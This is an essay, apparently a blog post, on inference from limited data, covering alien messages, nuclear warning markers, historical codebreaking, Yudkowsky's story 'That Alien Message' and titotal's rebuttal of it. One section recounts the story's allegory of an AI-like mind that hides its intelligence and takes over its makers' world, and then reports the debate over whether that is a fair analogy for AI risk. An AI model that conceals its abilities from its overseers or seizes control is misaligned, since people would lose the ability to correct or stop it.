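The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores waste from nuclear weapons production in a deep layer of salt, and someone who drills there in the distant future could release it. In 1993 Sandia National Laboratories published designs for warning markers by two panels of experts, who had to plan for readers up to 10,000 years from now. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and some scripts less than 4,000 years old are still undeciphered. One panel included Frank Drake and a contributor to the Voyager record, Jon Lomberg.

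The panels proposed using several kinds of message, so that a reader who missed one might understand another. They wanted warnings in several languages, pictures of frightened and sick faces, and diagrams with more detail for readers who know some science. One panel also designed landscapes, including a field of giant stone spikes, meant to frighten people who couldn't read anything. That panel's best-known text includes the line "this place is not a place of honor".

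It is hard to find a symbol that will keep its meaning. A skull now suggests poison or pirates, but medieval Christian artists often put one at the foot of the cross to stand for Adam, whom Christ's death would redeem. Even the three-bladed radiation sign, which dates from 1946, puzzles many people today. In 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced a second sign, with a skull and a running figure, for the most dangerous sources. A strip of pictures can also be misread. If it shows a healthy man touching a barrel and then falling ill, someone who reads it from the other end sees the barrel cure a sick man.

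A reader might also understand the warning and dig anyway. Robbers broke into Egyptian tombs because impressive monuments suggested that something valuable was inside. The panel's text denies that the site holds anything valuable, but any monument big enough to last 10,000 years will make people curious about what lies under it.

### How much common ground?

Supporters of mathematical messages argue that anyone who can build a radio telescope must be able to count and know about hydrogen and the speed of light. Critics such as Gombrich reply that two civilisations can know the same facts without sharing a way of representing them. Freudenthal's teacher, the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, had gone further in 1905, writing that "only an understanding that already exists, can be accompanied by language".

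The successful readings are weak evidence in this dispute, because every reader came from the same scientific culture as the sender. Both sides would expect a physicist from Stanford to be able to read a message by a planetary scientist from Caltech. Heller's test reached more people, but he found no successful solvers in Africa, China or India, though that may only reflect who used Twitter and read English. He concluded that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth because all its cultures are in contact. Atri, DeMarines and Haqq-Misra (2011), in *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, proposed a website where people around the world could exchange trial messages, arguing that a message for aliens should at least make sense to humans.

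The details of the tests support both sides. Reddick found the brackets and the equals sign from how often blocks occurred and where, and software found the width of the Arecibo message in a similar way. These steps support the mathematical side because they need little culture beyond the expectation that a message will have a regular structure. But the readers needed particular training to connect the patterns to the world. Sagan missed the chemistry, and Reddick relied on familiar formulas. This supports the critics, because readers with far more in common with the sender than any alien still missed part of the content.

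### The record

| | Constructed language, 2009 | Heller's message, 2016 | A Sign in Space, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | About 75,000 bits, sent roughly three times over with parts missing | 1,902,341 bits and six questions | A radio signal from Mars orbit |
| Background knowledge | University physics; the chemical make-up of the Sun | Binary numbers, physical constants and, for many, hints online | Cellular automata; atomic numbers and amino acids |
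| Labour or computing | About 12 hours, mostly with pencil and paper | A day or more for the earliest solvers, with short programs | Ten days for 5,000 people, then a year of trials, ending with one family's simulations |
| Check | Comparison with the text Busch had written | Heller's own answers | Five valid molecules, which the organisers confirmed; none for the meaning |

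## How much of each feat came from what the analysts already knew?

The codebreakers, decipherers and investigators relied on what they knew before they saw the fragment, just as Rachel Reddick used her knowledge of physics to read a constructed message. The table compares nine cases.

| Case | Fragment | Background knowledge | Labour or computing | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma daily keys, from 1940 | A guessed phrase and its ciphertext | The wiring of the wheels; stock phrases | Bombes, running through up to 60 wheel orders | A replica machine produced German |
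| Tunny's design, 1941–42 | 3,976 letters of key | The teleprinter code; the letters used in indicators | About four months by hand | 501 pins reproduced nearly 20,000 signs |
| Panther output, 1944 | 96 tyre mould numbers | Makers' numbering habits; a mould's daily output | Sorting and arithmetic | German records |
| Meaning of AF, 1942 | A two-letter label | Japanese place labels; Midway's water supply | Months of codebreaking, then one false message | A Japanese report of a water shortage |
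| Linear B, 1952 | Several thousand tablets | Kober's word endings; Cretan place names; Greek | Years of sorting | A newly found tablet with pictures |
| Laptop's RSA key, 2014 | An hour of sound | GnuPG's code; the public key | Automatic signal processing | The prime divides the public number |
| Burial in Tajikistan, 2022 | A short video and a photograph | Posts naming the district; a terrain model | One investigator comparing views | Disturbed ground in satellite images |
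| Letter to Marmont, 2026 | About 1,300 signs | A partial key; French | About six hours of GPT-6 Astra | Consistent French |
| Aluminium tubes, 2001–03 | Samples from one shipment | Iraq's past deception, but not its rockets' dimensions | More than a year of argument | A search after the invasion |

The fragments range from two letters to several thousand tablets, and background knowledge explains much of the difference in size. The work on Tunny comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same codebreakers attacked the same machine twice. They needed nearly 4,000 letters of key to work out its design, but only about 800 to find a later set of wheel patterns once they knew the design.

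The analysts in the last row had laboratories, plenty of time and the tubes themselves, but they reached the wrong answer, largely because they didn't know the size of an Iraqi rocket.

Background knowledge also saves labour, which mattered more for Enigma than saving data. A wheel's wiring is a reordering of 26 contacts and takes 88 bits to specify. The wiring of three wheels and the reflector takes about 308 bits, compared with 67 for the daily setting. By Shannon's formula, about 100 more letters of ciphertext would in principle have made up for not knowing the wiring. But nobody could have searched 2³⁰⁸ possible wirings, and Rejewski found the real one only with the help of stolen keys and operators' bad habits.

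The table leaves out the many fragments that led nowhere, so it can't show how often analysts with good background knowledge still fail.

Some of this knowledge could have come from reasoning alone. Rejewski's theorems about permutations, for example, don't depend on any facts about the world. But the London analysts needed evidence to know how many tyres a mould could produce in a day.

### The alien message

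Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world much like ours, except that the average IQ is 140 by our standards. One day the stars begin to change brightness, one per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People treat the changes as a string of bits.

They soon notice that the second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only seven places, while random groups would differ in about 16. From the 16,385th bit, the message roughly repeats itself, which suggests rows of 512 groups. The stars stop changing after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks, which makes a grid of 256 rows.

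Years later, two theories survive. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it is a cellular automaton. To test theories, people show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224. Ten years after the first grid, a second arrives, and its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects but none of the leading automaton theories. People have to make major revisions to their physics after the third grid, but they predict the fifth almost exactly. Millennia later, they realise that the senders are trying to teach them to say "rock".

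In the story, humans stand for an AI system and the slow-witted aliens stand for us. The humans hide their intelligence, work out how the aliens think and take control of the aliens' world. This takes three days in the aliens' time and half a billion years in the humans' time, so the humans have about 60 billion times as long to think.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might prefer Newton's mechanics. He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

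He accepts that one bit of data can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining probability, that repeating a message adds nothing new, and that a bit gives no information about anything it is completely uncorrelated with. But he thinks people assume, without good reason, that humans already come close to these limits.

The humans in the story know a great deal before the first star flickers. An early reader objected that they can decode the grids only because they have a physical world of their own to compare them with. In the story's closing argument, Yudkowsky replies that they would need only mathematics. He says people would still have invented vector spaces and projections without ever seeing a three-dimensional scene on a flat surface, and calculus without ever seeing a ball speed up.

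### Why a few frames might be enough

The less likely a hypothesis is at the start, the more evidence it needs. Raising it to even odds takes about −log₂(prior probability) bits, so a hypothesis with a prior of 1 in 1,024 needs about ten bits.

Yudkowsky sets the priors using Solomonoff induction, which treats each possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the data. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its prior, so a program 8,000 bits long has a prior of about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ and needs about 8,000 bits of evidence to overcome it. One reader guessed that the equations of general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits). One grid in the story contains more than 500 times as many bits. By this count, a few frames easily provide enough evidence for the equations.

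But a frame's evidence is smaller than the frame itself. Much of the data is repetition, and much of the rest describes the particular apple, the light and the camera's noise. To choose between two theories, the reasoner can use only the data that they predict differently:

bits in favour of the longer theory = bits of evidence that favour it − its extra length in bits

Suppose the equations of general relativity take 1,000 more bits to write than the rule "things speed up steadily towards the bottom of the picture". If both predict the same pixels, every frame has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds against relativity stay at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 whether there are three frames or three million.

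Other readers pointed out that the program must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which may take far more bits than the laws of physics do. The reasoner then has to find the right program among all the short ones. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem by assuming unlimited computing power, which no real reasoner has.

### The falling apple

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, argued that the claim about the apple is wrong or at least misleading. titotal took it to mean that a superintelligence would think Newton's law of gravity very probable after three frames, and relativity quite probable after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky said only that relativity would be under consideration, so titotal is attacking a somewhat stronger claim. But a theory that a reasoner has merely thought of is of little use until evidence favours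 it.

titotal agrees that the first frames would tell a superintelligence a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further across the picture than marks near its edge. Some marks vanish on one side, and new ones appear on the other. A good reasoner could conclude that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions.

The third frame shows acceleration. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame falls 5.4 millimetres by the second frame and another 16.3 by the third, so it is speeding up. But any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the reasoner needs a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. It also needs to know the size of the apple and the time between frames to express the acceleration in metres and seconds.

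After that, each frame adds less. titotal asks what frame 21 could add to the first 20 and compares the problem to photographing a dark room with the lens cap on, where a better camera would hardly help.

Under Newton's law, any two masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each accelerate towards the other at about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure is about ten times too low, which doesn't affect the argument.) In a one-second fall, each would move sideways by less than the radius of a hydrogen atom. The researchers who recovered speech from a crisp bag measured movements as small as a thousandth of a pixel. If each pixel covered a millimetre, each apple's movement would be about 75,000 times smaller.

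Averaging over more video would reduce random noise, but titotal points out that a breeze pushes the apples with billions of times more force than the gravity between them. If the air flowing between them tends to draw them together, the average will include that pull. To measure the attraction between two masses in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

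The apple's path does contain a faint trace of gravity getting stronger closer to the Earth, by about three parts in ten million over a metre, as Newton's law predicts. But by the end of a one-metre fall, air resistance affects the apple's acceleration about 100,000 times as much. To detect the trace, a reasoner would have to model the air extremely accurately, and the video shows the air only through its effect on the apple.

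Many other explanations fit the video. The camera might be on a steadily accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the reasoner has to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. Einstein began from the fact that a person in a closed box can't tell steady acceleration, like the spaceship's, from gravity. The video might therefore help a reasoner think of relativity, but it gives no reason to prefer that theory.

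Astronomers had much better evidence to choose between Newton and Einstein. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38), a difference that took very precise observations over a long period to measure. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers measured during an eclipse.

titotal's pictures of the apple and the grass also turn out to be computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner that confidently deduced relativity from them would have been wrong.

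Some readers replied that a real photograph contains much more information than a drawing. It can show rainbow fringes from the edges of the lens, and sunlight has a characteristic mix of colours. A superintelligence might use these to work out the laws of electromagnetism, and then Einstein's special theory of relativity, which doesn't cover gravity. This is a better route than starting from the fall itself, but an ordinary camera records only three broad bands of colour, so most of the detail is lost. titotal adds that the colours of a glowing object depend on its temperature, which the reasoner doesn't know either.

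### Guessing the right idea

A related debate in 2022 was about how a reasoner would come up with the idea of a three-dimensional scene. One participant estimated that the shortest programs for drawing such a scene take about 64 bytes, or 512 bits. If every atom in the universe tested a billion programs a second for 100 billion years, they would cover all the programs only up to about 44 bytes long.

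Another participant thought a patient mathematician could find the idea without searching blindly. After seeing that the data formed a grid, the mathematician would list things a grid might represent, and "a flat picture of solid shapes" would be among the first million. Choosing from a million ideas takes only 20 bits, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the idea takes 20 bits or about 500. For someone who already knows geometry, 20 seems closer. But the mathematician's list is itself background knowledge, and the first participant replied that people had written such drawing programs only because they already understood light.

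### Files without labels

In June 2022, a LessWrong reader who had followed the debate gave the forum's other readers a 16,760-byte file as a test, with no explanation. They had two weeks to find the process that had generated the file, and they found it in two days.

One of them noticed that the file had a pattern that repeated every eight bytes, which is the length of a common computer format for decimal numbers. Read this way, the file became 2,095 numbers between about −4 and 4.2, starting with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. Some later numbers were exactly half of earlier ones, and others came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15. A solver then found the rule. The program takes the next two numbers in line. If either is larger than 2, ignoring its sign, the program adds half of the first number to the end of the line and moves on by one. Otherwise it adds three new numbers and moves on by two:

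```
next two numbers    what the program does       new numbers
 1.3    2.1         halves the first            0.65
 2.1   -0.5         halves the first            1.05
-0.5    0.65        multiplies and adds 1,      0.675  -1.15  1.15
                    subtracts both ways
```

The solver's program reproduced the file exactly. A few hundred characters of code accounted for 134,080 bits, so the solution was certainly right.

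The solvers had two advantages they wouldn't have had with a real alien message. They knew the number format, and the file contained every step of the calculation. The organiser's harder sequel, *Challenge*, removed both. Its program was about as short, but it worked with whole numbers and ran for nearly ten minutes. The organiser said they would be shocked if anyone solved it, and none of the replies contains a solution. In Shannon's terms, the file probably contains enough data to determine the program, but finding the program takes too much work.

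Another participant hid a picture in a file that was meant to look like the output of an alien camera. It had a header, error-checking bits and an unusual 24-bit code for each pixel. One solver divided the bits into the wrong groups but could still make out the picture, and worked out the rest of the format within days. The solver calculated that about 63 percent of the information left after compression was random noise that the author had added.

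The picture showed a crystal of bismuth, and an image search found the stock photograph it came from. Without that outside knowledge, the solver would have had a clear picture but not known what it showed.

The camera file's author argued that a file can reveal its structure without revealing its meaning. For example, an analyst might find that a long record from a sensor repeats every 20 bytes and that four of those bytes change slowly. The analyst can't tell whether those bytes give a pressure in kilopascals or in pounds per square inch, because changing the units multiplies every number by the same factor. More data from the same sensor won't settle this. An analyst who can use the sensor could squeeze it and see what happens, which is how engineers usually work out unknown file formats.

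### Laws and particular facts

Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible for general laws than for particular facts. A law of physics affects everything in every frame, just as an Enigma key affects every letter of a message, so even a short sample may contain evidence of it. Tomorrow's key has no effect on today's messages, so if the Germans chose it at random, even a perfect reasoner with all of today's traffic could only guess it.

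Besides laws, the humans in the story work out that the aliens reproduce asexually. In a discussion of the animated version that Writer (2024) posted as *That Alien Message*, titotal called this passage ridiculous because there are far too many ways for a creature that touches rocks to evolve. The objection is fair. The humans have thousands of years of frames and see the aliens signalling to one another, so they can reasonably guess that the aliens are social, but nothing in the video seems to depend on how the aliens reproduce.

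titotal also called the story "a really bad analogy for AI risk". Its humans have a universe to compute with and can do physical experiments, while an AI system has only what people give it. People would also have dealt with weaker AI systems first and might have learned from them to be careful. Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the analogy is poor, but thought the story a reasonable way to see why vastly superhuman AI systems would be an existential problem if their goals were wrong and people took no other serious precautions. Another commenter thought that nobody should reason from any analogy alone, so its flaws don't make it worthless.

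### How much data can better reasoning save?

A perfect reasoner, who halves the list of hypotheses with each observation, can find the right one of a billion equally likely hypotheses in 30 observations. A reasoner who eliminates only a quarter of the list each time needs 72, or 2.4 times as many, and the ratio is the same for a trillion hypotheses. A reasoner who gets only a thousandth of a bit from each observation needs 1,000 times as many as the perfect one. Better reasoning can therefore save only the data that people currently waste, which is a great deal if they waste most of it.

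Yudkowsky thinks scientists waste nearly all the information in their data, but the codebreakers wasted little. MVUEH, the Enigma message that GPT-6 Astra read in 2026, was only two to four times as long as its unicity distance, the shortest length at which a message is expected to have only one plausible solution. A perfect reasoner could have read a shorter message, but not one of ten letters.

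One critic argued in 2022 that better prediction brings smaller and smaller rewards. An insurer who charges $100,000 for a policy that pays out $1,000,000 breaks even if customers have a 90 percent chance of never claiming. If the insurer can pick out customers with a 99 percent chance, it makes an average of $90,000 on each policy. Improving that to 99.9 percent adds only $9,000, and going from there to 99.99 percent adds $900.

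The value of the last step in finding a key depends on the cipher. A codebreaker who has 24 of an Enigma's 26 plugboard letters right can already read much of the message, so the last step adds little. With a 128-bit AES key, having 127 bits right still produces gibberish, and the message becomes readable only when the last bit is right too.

### AI systems with and without background knowledge

Unlike the mind watching the apple, AI systems have read a large part of what people have written. The AI models that solved old ciphers in 2026 drew on related documents. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* predicted that AI models would soon have a few abilities that look like magic, probably starting with locating photographs. By Anthropic's measurements, its best models are now close to having that ability.

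The ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI-3 test to measure reasoning without this advantage. The test consists of small interactive puzzles that need little prior knowledge. The player gets no instructions and has to find out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the puzzles. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard set-up, and 99.9 percent on a set-up with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed.

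The low scores in March suggest that the models' broad knowledge didn't help them much with unfamiliar rules. The rise since then could come from better reasoning, but also from training on similar puzzles, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Unlike the apple video, the test also lets the player run the kind of experiment that titotal says a reasoner needs, such as pressing a button to see what it does.

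Identifying an anonymous writer depends much more on background knowledge. Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits of information. Suppose a writer mentions being a vet in a town of 20,000 people. The town supplies about 19 bits, and if one person in 5,000 is a vet, the job supplies another 12. That leaves about four people, and one more detail, such as having twins, could identify the writer.

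But the post doesn't contain the writer's name. In 2026 studies, language models identified anonymous writers by comparing the jobs, places, interests and perhaps style in their posts with what the same people had posted elsewhere, much as an investigator matches an anonymous phone record to a person's known movements. If neither the vet nor anyone else has put those details online under the vet's name, even a better model would have nothing to match the post to.
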